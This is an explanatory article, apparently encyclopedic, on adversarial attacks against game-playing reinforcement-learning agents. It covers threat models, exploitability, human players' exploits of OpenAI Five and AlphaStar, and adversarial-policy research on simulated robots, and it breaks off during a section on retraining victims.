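# Adversarial attacks on game-playing agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

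## How game-playing agents receive their inputs and where an adversary can act

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent is a deliberate attempt to make a trained program misplay or lose. Agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, in which they played enormous numbers of games and gradually shifted towards whatever had earned a higher score. AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019, plays StarCraft II, where two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. OpenAI Five, from the company OpenAI, plays Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team loses when the main structure in its base falls.

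AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players on StarCraft II's official server (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Human players still found ways to beat both programs, and researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with moves a beginner could answer. Which attacks are possible depends on what data a program receives during play and who controls that data.

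### One step of play

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, which is data about the game such as pixels, a board, or a list of units and their attributes. Its policy is a function that uses what the agent has observed to assign a probability to each possible action. The program then samples an action from these probabilities, and the game engine carries it out, advances the game and sends the next observation.

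Suppose a StarCraft observation lists eight of the agent's soldiers and three enemy soldiers walking towards them. The policy might give "attack" a probability of 0.7 and "retreat" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other actions. In AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AlphaStar has 139 million weights, of which it needs 55 million during play, and OpenAI Five has about 159 million. Both networks carry a memory from one step to the next, because most of the enemy's forces are usually out of sight and the agent has to act on what it observed earlier.

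During training, the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The training algorithm changes the weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. AlphaStar's main reward came only at the end of the game and was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with γ set to 1. Its designers added smaller rewards for following strategies sampled from human games.

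OpenAI Five used a much more detailed reward. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, lost 1 point for dying, and earned points for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings. The designers then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. These rewards are used only during training. A trained agent only maps observations to actions, so an adversary can target the observations, the actions or the game itself.

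OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained mostly through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five learned its moves without human games, playing 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, then moved to league training, a form of self-play against a population that includes opponents trained to find weaknesses.

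### What AlphaStar received

At each step, AlphaStar received a small overview map and a list of every unit it could observe, with each unit's attributes. The data came through the game's raw interface, which reports units directly as numbers. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) details the format for a later family of agents built on the same interface. These agents receive a list of up to 512 entries of 43 numbers each, eight map layers of 128 by 128 cells that show features such as terrain height and the area within sight, and totals such as the minerals in stock. If more than 512 units and effects exist at once, which is rare, the network does not receive the rest.

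The interface hides roughly what the game hides from a person. The list omits enemy units in the fog of war, the part of the map that none of the agent's own units can see. AlphaStar also had a camera. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it received only the owner, displayed type and position, and it could place buildings only inside the view. Moving the camera was itself an action. This restriction weakened the agent. Among agents trained only on human games, the version with a camera won 87% of games against the game's built-in "elite" opponent, compared with 96% for a version without one.

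In other respects AlphaStar had an advantage over human players, because the list included facts they must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit or the time until it can attack again.

Each action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to observe next, which allows about 10²⁶ choices at each step. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions, including camera movements, in any 5 seconds. According to DeepMind's project summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), one such action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, so it may count as up to three on the game's own counter.

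AlphaStar's response took effect about 110 milliseconds after a frame appeared. A second delay matters more to an opponent. The agent decided in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, and it could not respond to anything sudden until then.

### What OpenAI Five received

OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. Every copy received about 16,000 values per step, of which 1,200 were categorical, such as the name of an item, and 14,534 were numbers or yes-or-no flags. Most of the values described units. The format had room for 189 units, with entries for position, facing direction, attack damage, movement speed and health over the last 16 steps. The five copies received nearly the same data because a Dota 2 team shares its vision. When an enemy hero walked into the fog of war, the system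 repeated its last observation of that hero.

These values first came from the game's programming interface for automated players, and later from a faster collection method that OpenAI developed with Valve, the game's publisher. Ordinary software called an encoder arranged the game state into arrays. At this stage, OpenAI Five normalised its numerical inputs by subtracting each input's running average, dividing by its standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5.

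Suppose a quantity has averaged 10 in past games with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 18 enters the network as 2, while a reading of 50 becomes 10 and is then clipped to 5. This limited how much a false number could change a single numerical input if it was inserted before this stage. Categorical inputs had no such limit, because a wrong item name identifies a different item.

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. It reacted to surprises in 167 to 267 milliseconds. Each action combined a main command (move, attack, use a particular spell) with a target unit, a position offset and a short delay. Hand-written filters first removed unavailable commands, such as a spell still recharging. In the two games against Team OG, this left an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions per step, depending on the hero.

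OpenAI Five also used hand-written scripts to buy items, choose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and control the courier that carries items. A weakness in its play could therefore come from one of these scripts rather than the network.

### Why neither system read the screen

A person playing either game looks at a rendered picture and clicks on things to learn more. OpenAI gave two reasons for not having its agent play this way. The project was about planning and decision-making, not vision, and rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing bill many times over. In an earlier account of the system, OpenAI (2018) estimated that rendering alone would require thousands of graphics processors.

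*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game's research interface, explains that the software did not yet produce colour images. The software supplied simplified map layers and, separately, a raw list of units. The paper calls using the raw list "cheating" in comparisons with humans, because an agent without a camera gets every visible unit at once. AlphaStar used raw data with a camera restriction.

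The input format affects how an adversary could attack the inputs. The best-known attacks on neural networks change many pixels of a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. Because a list of units has no pixels, an adversary would have to report a false health value, shift a unit's listed position by a few cells, or add a unit that does not exist. Some of these changes are easy to catch by checking them against the rules of the game.

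### Four points of attack

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which states what the adversary can see, what it can change and what resources it can use. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. Sorting them by the access an adversary needs gives a slightly different list, which is more practical for someone who runs such an agent.

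**Playing against the agent** requires the least access. The adversary plays the other side of the game using legal moves. It can influence what the victim observes only through actions in the game, such as building an unusual army or walking somewhere unexpected, so the observations remain accurate. A human with an ordinary account can do this. So can a program trained against this particular victim, known as an adversarial policy, but training one takes many games and therefore requires either a copy of the victim or long access to it.

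**Changing the position or the legal actions** requires control over how the game is set up. The adversary might choose the starting position, edit the map or remove one of the victim's options. The victim still receives accurate data about the game's actual state. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies changes that stay fixed during play and produce situations the agent could have reached in the original environment. Such an attack needs no live connection to the agent, and the same situations can arise by accident when the agent is used in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in.

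An agent needs information about which actions are legal, and an adversary can tamper with it. The 2017 StarCraft interface sends a list of available actions with each observation, and OpenAI Five's filters served a similar purpose. An adversary who edits the list can remove moves from the agent's options. A more intrusive attack overwrites the action after the agent has chosen it. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such attacks require control of the channel that carries the agent's actions, and typically access to its network as well.

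**Altering the observation in transit** means changing the data after it leaves the game and before it reaches the network. The game itself is unchanged, but the victim acts on false data. The adversary has to make these changes, called perturbations, during play, often at every step, and usually limits the size of each one so that it is hard to notice. In OpenAI Five, the adversary would have to intercept the data somewhere on its way from the game engine through the encoder to the network. No published experiment appears to have altered the input data of either OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, so the evidence on this kind of attack comes from other, mostly smaller agents.

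**Tampering with training**, for example by corrupting the rewards or recorded games an agent learns from, is a separate threat. The attacks covered here target agents that are already trained.

How much an adversary knows about a system is independent of what it can control. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge, with a range of grey-box cases in between. For game-playing agents, the useful distinction is whether the adversary has the network's weights (white-box) or not (black-box). An adversary with a full copy of a victim's weights may use them to search for a winning plan, then carry it out using only legal moves. Researchers often grant the adversary white-box knowledge even where a real one would lack it, because they want to measure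 the worst case.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a measure for the first kind of attack, the one made through legal play. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed strategy. Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against that strategy than it could win against perfect play. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), which covers two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a first player's strategy σ₁ is

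ε(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂

where b₂(σ₁) is the most the second player can earn on average against σ₁, and v₂ is what the second player earns when both sides play perfectly.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Score a win as 1 point, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three pure strategies to try:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average points |
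|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% (against rock) | 20% (against scissors) | +0.3 |
| Rock | 20% (against scissors) | 30% (against paper) | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.2 |

The best response is to always play paper, because mixing in anything else would lower the average. Perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time, which nobody can beat, so v₂ is 0 and the player's exploitability is 0.3.

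The same player wins an average of 0.1 points a game against an opponent who always plays rock and 0.2 against one who always plays scissors, so it would look strong in a tournament against only those two. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward agents that profit from those opponents' particular flaws but are themselves easy to beat. AlphaStar's rating has a similar limit. Vinyals and colleagues state that their anonymous online matches did not directly measure how far people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly.

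A best response need not be a strong strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent who always plays paper loses every game to anyone who plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, more than three times that of the player it beats. Likewise, an adversary that defeats a champion program may otherwise be a poor player.

Published exploitability figures may not be directly comparable, because definitions vary. *Student of Games* (2021) averages over the two players. If both use the 50-30-20 strategy, the average is again 0.3, but if one plays perfectly, it falls to 0.15. Many experiments report a win rate instead. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent who wins 90% of games and loses the rest earns 0.8 points a game, which is the figure to compare with exploitability.

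Exploitability also assumes that no one has tampered with the victim's observations. A perfect strategy guarantees its score against every legal opponent, but falsified observations void that guarantee. Even a flawless chess player will blunder if shown the wrong board. For attacks on observations, the appropriate measure is the score an agent keeps under the strongest attack the threat model allows.

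The best response to a fixed agent is quick to find in rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can compute it in StarCraft, Dota 2 or Go. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes approximating it by training an opponent against the agent with reinforcement learning. The opponent's score is a lower bound on what a true best response would score, so a high score proves a weakness, while a low one may only mean that the search was too short or covered the wrong strategies. The paper also suggests recording how much training the opponent needed, since two agents can be equally exploitable in principle while one is far harder to exploit in practice. A person who repeatedly plays the same agent and tries different odd plans is doing a slower version of the same search.

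## How human players exploited OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI opened its Dota 2 programs to the public twice, in 2017 and 2019, and players looked for unusual strategies that could beat them. AlphaStar received less of this scrutiny. DeepMind released eleven games that AlphaStar had played against two professionals, and later in 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously online.

One defeat is weak evidence of a flaw in an agent, because strong players regularly beat each other. A strategy that keeps working against the same agent is much better evidence, especially if the people using it could not have won by playing normally.

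### The one-on-one bot of 2017

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, in which each player controls a single hero. Both bases send out computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, which move along a lane towards the enemy and attack whatever they meet. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying one of the enemy towers that guard the lane.

In August 2017 OpenAI took the bot to The International, the Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results against professionals that week, including a 10–0 win over Arteezy, one of the top players. That Monday, a player named Pajkatt won one game out of three with an unusual purchase, an early magic wand. The wand stores a charge whenever a nearby enemy visibly casts a spell, and its owner can spend the charges to regain health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it appeared to be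 winning, then used the wand to heal.

The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it misjudged this one because of how OpenAI had set up its training. It bought items from one of a few dozen lists that OpenAI had approved, and none of them included an early wand, so it had never faced an opponent with one in its games against itself.

OpenAI added Pajkatt's shopping list to the approved ones and kept training the bot. On the Thursday, another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot now cast its spells out of the enemy's sight. This stops the enemy's wand from charging, a rule OpenAI's staff had not known about. Sumail lost 6–0 to that version and called it unbeatable, but he won at least one of three games against the previous day's version.

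OpenAI also set up the bot at the event for anyone to play, and visitors played more than 1,000 games, trying to beat it by any means possible. Three kinds of plan succeeded:

- **Creep pulling.** The player walked up to the bot's creeps just as they appeared, deep in the bot's territory, and got them to give chase. By repeating this, the player ended up with dozens of creeps following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell through attrition.
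- **An early speed advantage.** The player bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made their hero much faster than the bot's at the start of the game. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get a second.
- **Level-1 razes.** A raze is a burst of damage that lands at a set distance in front of the hero. Several highly rated players killed the bot at the very start of the game by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

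The razes took a great deal of skill, so they are partly good play. Creep pulling is a clearer exploit because the player wins without having to outfight the bot. OpenAI did not say how many games the visitors won, so their win rate can't be compared with the bot's record against professionals. Some odd plans also failed, such as an attempt by a player called SirActionSlacks to distract the bot with a rush of couriers.

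OpenAI said these weaknesses could be fixed in much the same way as the wand. During the project it had also used a broader remedy, which was to randomise the properties of units in training, such as their health, speed and starting level. OpenAI wrote the following year that its first agent, in March 2017, defeated scripted bots but "got confused against humans", and that it started to beat people after the randomisation was introduced. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose.

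This approach has an advantage over adding one shopping list at a time, because an agent that has trained against heroes of many speeds has some experience of an unusually fast opponent, whichever items made it fast. But OpenAI did not publish a controlled comparison or report testing the randomised bot against the three plans from the event. It also warned that patching would not be enough for the five-on-five game, where a program would have to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

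### OpenAI Five's defeats in 2018

OpenAI Five's first public defeat, in August 2018, was due more to its heroes than to how it played them. Before a game of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a stage called the draft. Some combinations of heroes work badly together or against a particular enemy team, so a game can be lopsided before it begins.

OpenAI Five had a way to judge drafts. Its network had an extra output that estimated the chance of winning, so OpenAI made up a fake opening observation for each of about 11 million possible match-ups and read off the estimate. A search program then used these numbers to pick heroes. OpenAI (2018) describes how this worked in a best-of-three against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally:

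| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Its estimated chance of winning after the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Five | 95% | Won in under 22 minutes |
| 2 | OpenAI Five | 76.2% | Won in under 25 minutes |
| 3 | The audience | 2.9% | Lost in under 36 minutes |

The audience deliberately chose a bad line-up. At one point in the third game the estimate rose to 17%, but the human team won.

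The people who caused this defeat changed the starting position, which an ordinary opponent cannot do, and took no part in the play itself. It is also unclear how much of the result was specific to OpenAI Five, because nobody tested whether a human team would have lost with the same heroes. The network's own estimate suggests that it rated the position as bad rather than being fooled by it.

Later that month OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese stars. A third party supplied the line-ups. Until shortly before the event, OpenAI Five had played with five invulnerable couriers, one for each hero, which constantly brought healing items and let it attack almost without pause. A new rule gave each team a single courier that the enemy could kill, and OpenAI Five had trained under it for only six days.

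In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI nevertheless doubted that the courier rule had caused the losses. OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, which lasted about 51 and 45 minutes. The losses look like ordinary defeats by better players, with no sign of a trick that either team could have repeated, and more training seems to have solved the problem. According to OpenAI (2019), the version that beat Team OG the following April was trained with eight times as much compute and won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the test used an update of the game on which the older version had not trained.

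### The 2019 Arena

After OG lost 2–0 to OpenAI Five, its player N0tail said the team would surely take at least one game out of five. With 50 games, he expected them to win "very very reliably". The machine-learning blogger Irpan (2019), who reported the remark, added that N0tail saw exploitable flaws in how the program played around vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. Irpan also expected the public to find some simple exploit, because so many people would be trying.

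OpenAI ran OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April 2019 to test whether human players could exploit the program. Anyone could sign up to play. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, learning was switched off, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. Players shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, and were in effect searching together for a best response to the program.

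OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, a win rate of 99.4%. But Berner and colleagues report in a footnote that the human team abandoned 3,140 of the games OpenAI Five won, sometimes right after the draft. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The correction barely changes the program's win rate, but it raises the human win rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. Neither figure is exactly right. Many teams quit because they were already losing, so excluding their games is slightly unfair to OpenAI Five, but a team that left after the draft had not tested the program at all. Some press coverage mixed up the two counts. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4%, which belongs to the larger total.

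The first human win came only after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and one of them won ten games in a row. The other 28 had at most 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of those teams won exactly once. Most of the human wins could therefore have come from teams playing unusually well in a single game. But a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so the team that did so had very probably found a plan that made it the favourite.

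According to ONE Esports, the team used a strategy called split-pushing, in which players take one of the Dota 2 map's three lanes and attack the buildings along it while avoiding large fights. This gave OpenAI Five's heroes fewer fights to win. The team also killed the program's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 resist most damage unless enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not simply walk in and destroy them.

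Its players also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes or to attack a building and leave. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its Ancient, the main structure in its base. The team bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

OpenAI Five had shown a hint of this weakness early in training. Berner and colleagues recall that it put large group fights ahead of gathering resources and fell far behind if the enemy avoided fighting. Later versions were more flexible but still relied heavily on group battles, which opponents avoided by split-pushing.

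Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the program's hand-written scripts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but that it could still learn to handle invisibility. He also pointed out that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that ordinary game bots suffer from. The results support him. The split-pushing plan was repeatable, but it took skill, and the 115 people who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, when a rating of about 5,500 already put a player in the top 1%.

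Even so, the 99% win rate is a poor guide to OpenAI Five's exploitability, because most teams had not found a good plan, let alone one close to a best response. Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the Arena in the final version of the training system, gives a better lower bound. It won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which is at least 0.96 points a game on the scale from −1 to 1. Rerun had not trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five and was probably just the stronger player. An agent can therefore be highly exploitable without having a strange blind spot, simply because much better play is possible.

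### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals, all played in December 2018. Five were against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). The two men had little chance to exploit any weakness in these games because they did not face the same opponent twice. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) explains that "AlphaStar" was then a collection of agents that tended to use different strategies, and that the professionals met eleven of them in eleven games. A weakness that MaNa spotted in one agent might not exist in the next.

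MaNa won the eleventh game, a live exhibition match on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar had built a large army, mostly of stalkers, a type of walking unit, and was marching it towards MaNa's base. MaNa loaded a couple of units into a warp prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in the middle of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around and marched it home, although according to The Escapist the units were not a serious threat and AlphaStar could have ignored them and continued its attack.

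MaNa's warp prism, a flying transport, could pick up its passengers and leave before AlphaStar's army did any harm, then return once the army had gone. AlphaStar kept responding by sending its army back. A human player would probably have left a few units at home or built a single phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot down transports. AlphaStar instead sent three oracles after the warp prism, which are flying units that cannot shoot at anything in the air.

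While the army walked back and forth, MaNa had time to build the force that won the game, made up of immortals, heavily armoured units that do well against stalkers. How much the harassment contributed to the win is debatable. In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a discussion on a StarCraft forum, one poster recalled MaNa saying that the drops had not won the match. This account is second-hand, but it fits the game, since the drops gave MaNa time to build the immortals that destroyed the army.

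MaNa had good reason to avoid an early battle. Korzekwa found that in the December games against MaNa, AlphaStar six times averaged more than 500 actions a minute, with perfect accuracy, for over five seconds of combat. None of the human professionals in the recordings clearly matched this while fighting. MaNa won by avoiding the direct fights that the program was best at, as the split-pushing team in the Arena had done.

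### Whether the camera explains the loss

The agent in the exhibition match was also new. Its ten predecessors could observe every visible part of the map at once, while this prototype had to move a camera. Korzekwa considers three explanations for its defeat: it could not cope with the camera, it had trained for too short a time, or AlphaStar had always had flaws of this kind and MaNa had found one.

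Korzekwa favours the first two. The agent seemed worse than the earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army, as one would expect if it could no longer view both places at once. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December.

DeepMind reported evidence that the camera alone was not to blame. It trained two more agents, one with a camera and one without, and the camera agent became almost as strong, with an estimated rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. But if no other agent on that leaderboard harassed its opponents with a warp prism, an agent could reach a high rating without learning to defend against this.

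The Escapist's account supports the third explanation. It reports that AlphaStar had also moved its army as one block in the earlier matches, and that MaNa had noticed. AlphaStar's response to the drops also supports this explanation. Having to control a camera makes it harder to manage two places at once, but it does not explain why AlphaStar, having found a flying transport over its base, chased it with units that could not shoot it.

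The weakness looks strategic, though the camera and the short training probably made it worse. One game is not enough to settle this. The obvious test was to have MaNa repeat the plan in several games against a fully trained agent, with and without the camera, but DeepMind does not appear to have published one. Nobody knows whether the harassment, which worked repeatedly within one game, would have worked in another.

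### The anonymous ladder games

In July 2019, DeepMind and StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play on the game's ranked online ladder in Europe against people who had agreed to take part. It used anonymous accounts, and the ladder's usual matchmaking system chose the maps and opponents. AlphaStar had no information about its opponents' identities either.

Vinyals and colleagues tested three final agents, one for each of the game's playable races, over 30 games each:

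| AlphaStar's race | Games won out of 30 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

AlphaStar's agents ranked near the top of the region's 90,000 players (a figure from Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*), but still lost 29 of the 90 games. Matchmaking is meant to pair players of similar strength, so a strong player will lose a fair number of ladder games without having any special weakness.

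Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant circumstances, which is why they included a caveat about repeated play. A rating is based on the assumption that a player's chance of beating a given opponent stays about the same from one game to the next. That chance changes if people recognise the agent, study its habits and share what they learn. Anonymity kept the rating meaningful by making such learning difficult.

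Korzekwa mentions that players still tried to work out whether they had met AlphaStar and posted recordings of the suspicious games. Some experienced players who watched such games complained that the agents scouted little and rarely adapted their army to the opponent's. A determined opponent could exploit habits like these, but the complaints don't show that anyone did.

The ladder and the Arena therefore tested different things. In the Arena, people knew they were playing OpenAI Five, met the same frozen version each time and could come back with a better plan. DeepMind does not appear to have published results from a comparable test of AlphaStar, and AlphaStar's ladder rating cannot show whether it was harder to exploit than OpenAI Five.

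### No known attack on either system's input data

All the human players described here won through legal play, and the audience in 2018 changed only the choice of heroes. In every case the agent received accurate data about the game. There still appears to be no published attack that alters the data sent to OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. The closest work on a famous game-playing system is on Go. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) adds meaningless moves to board positions and finds that strong Go programs then make mistakes a beginner could spot.

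One likely reason is that none of these players could access the data going into the network. The public could only play against or alongside OpenAI Five, and only for a few days, while the ladder players did not know which of their opponents was AlphaStar.

OpenAI fed its own network invented observations of opening positions to get estimates for judging drafts, not to cause mistakes. It also found out by accident how the program coped with missing data, because OpenAI Five's observations for a time left out shrapnel zones, areas of falling projectiles that human players can see on the screen. The program walked into these zones but learned to walk out again because it could observe its health dropping. An attacker who also falsified the health value would have removed that clue, but nobody has reported trying this on OpenAI Five.

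## Opponents trained to defeat a fixed agent

The Arena players who beat OpenAI Five searched for its weaknesses by hand. A program can automate this search if it has a copy of the agent to practise against. The attacker freezes the victim so that it stops learning, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent to beat it. The new agent is called an adversarial policy, and it wins using only legal moves.

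*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) proposed the threat model of an opponent trained to defeat a fixed agent, and tested it on simulated robots. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the victim's observations directly, which few real opponents can do.

### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

A two-player game of this kind has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a transition rule T. The rule takes the current state s and both players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state. Write α for the adversary and ν for the victim. If both players are learning, each faces a problem that keeps changing. Once the victim's policy π_ν is frozen, its behaviour is as regular as the physics of the game, and the adversary can treat it as part of the environment:

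T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | s)

The same substitution turns the adversary's reward into a function of its own actions and the state. This leaves a one-player reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary looks for the policy π_α with the highest expected sum of future rewards. If the victim has a memory, as AlphaStar does, the state must include the memory's contents, which the adversary cannot observe.

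A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock and never changes strategy is a simple example of a victim. Against this player, only paper wins more often than it loses. An adversary who knows nothing about the player's habits can discover this by playing each move many times and counting the results. In a larger game, the adversary may know all the rules and still not know T_α, because it does not know how the victim will respond. It therefore has to learn by trial and error.

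The attacker needs unlimited play against a victim that stays the same, but does not need the victim's weights, so this is a black-box attack. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it to avoid introducing new faults. Unlimited play is harder to get, because a company that offers its agent only through online matches can limit how often anyone plays it. The company cannot limit play against a copy on the attacker's own computers.

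In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022) experimented with adversaries that also use the victim's internal state.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had already trained and released. The agents control robot bodies in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Each one observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There were four games:

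| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if it does not get there |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to put a ball between goalposts, and a goalkeeper tries to stop it |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoid robots share a round arena, and one wins by staying up after the other has fallen |
| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged robots |

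The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as any victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores. At the end of each game, it received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or draw.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method also used to train OpenAI Five. After each batch of games, PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the average from that position, then makes the better actions more likely. To keep training stable, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%, in one update.

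In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversaries in Kick and Defend also won without standing.

The adversary in Sumo Humans loses immediately if it falls, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The attack performed poorly in Sumo Ants.

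To test whether any opponent this odd would confuse the victims, Gleave and colleagues had them play one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so strangeness alone was not enough there. But they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where the kicker often fails on its own.

The 86% figure is for the best of five training runs. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues later repeated the method on the same game with eight runs, and the adversaries won only a little over 50% on average. A single run may produce an adversary not much better than a normal opponent, but this is only a small obstacle to an attacker, who can train several and keep the best.

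### Blinding the victim

If the adversary wins because of what the victim observes, hiding the adversary should help the victim. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the victim's observation that gives the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They did not retrain either side. These are the results in You Shall Not Pass:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
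|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding made the runner much worse against a normal blocker, which it could no longer avoid. Against the adversary, however, it went from losing most games to winning 99%. The adversary's body was still on the track, so it had been winning through its posture's effect on the inputs to the runner's network, rather than by physically stopping the runner.

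Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test with their own copies of the attack. Blinding the victim raised the runner's win rate from 48% to 97% and the kicker's from 45% to 97%. In Sumo Humans, however, it lowered the victim's win rate from 34% to 12%, and draws made up the difference. The evidence that these adversaries win by confusing their victims is strong for the first two games but weak for sumo.

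Gleave and colleagues suspected that an adversary does more damage when it controls more of the victim's inputs. The adversary controls 24 input values in Sumo Humans, where the attack had some success, and 15 in Sumo Ants, where it had little. This comparison is weak support because the four-legged robots in Sumo Ants are probably also harder to topple.

The researchers also examined the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute on the way to an action. They recorded activations over 20,000 timesteps of play against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model that describes them as a mixture of 20 clusters. They then used the model to estimate how likely new activations were, and those from games against the adversary were the least likely.

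The activations show that the adversary puts the victim in unfamiliar situations, but they don't explain why the victim falls. The randomly moving opponent produced activations that were nearly as unlikely, yet it almost never won at You Shall Not Pass. The adversary seems to have learned to create the small fraction of unfamiliar situations that make the victim fail.

### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the runner, continuing its training from its existing weights. One version played only the adversary, and the other played either the adversary or a normal opponent, chosen at random for each game.

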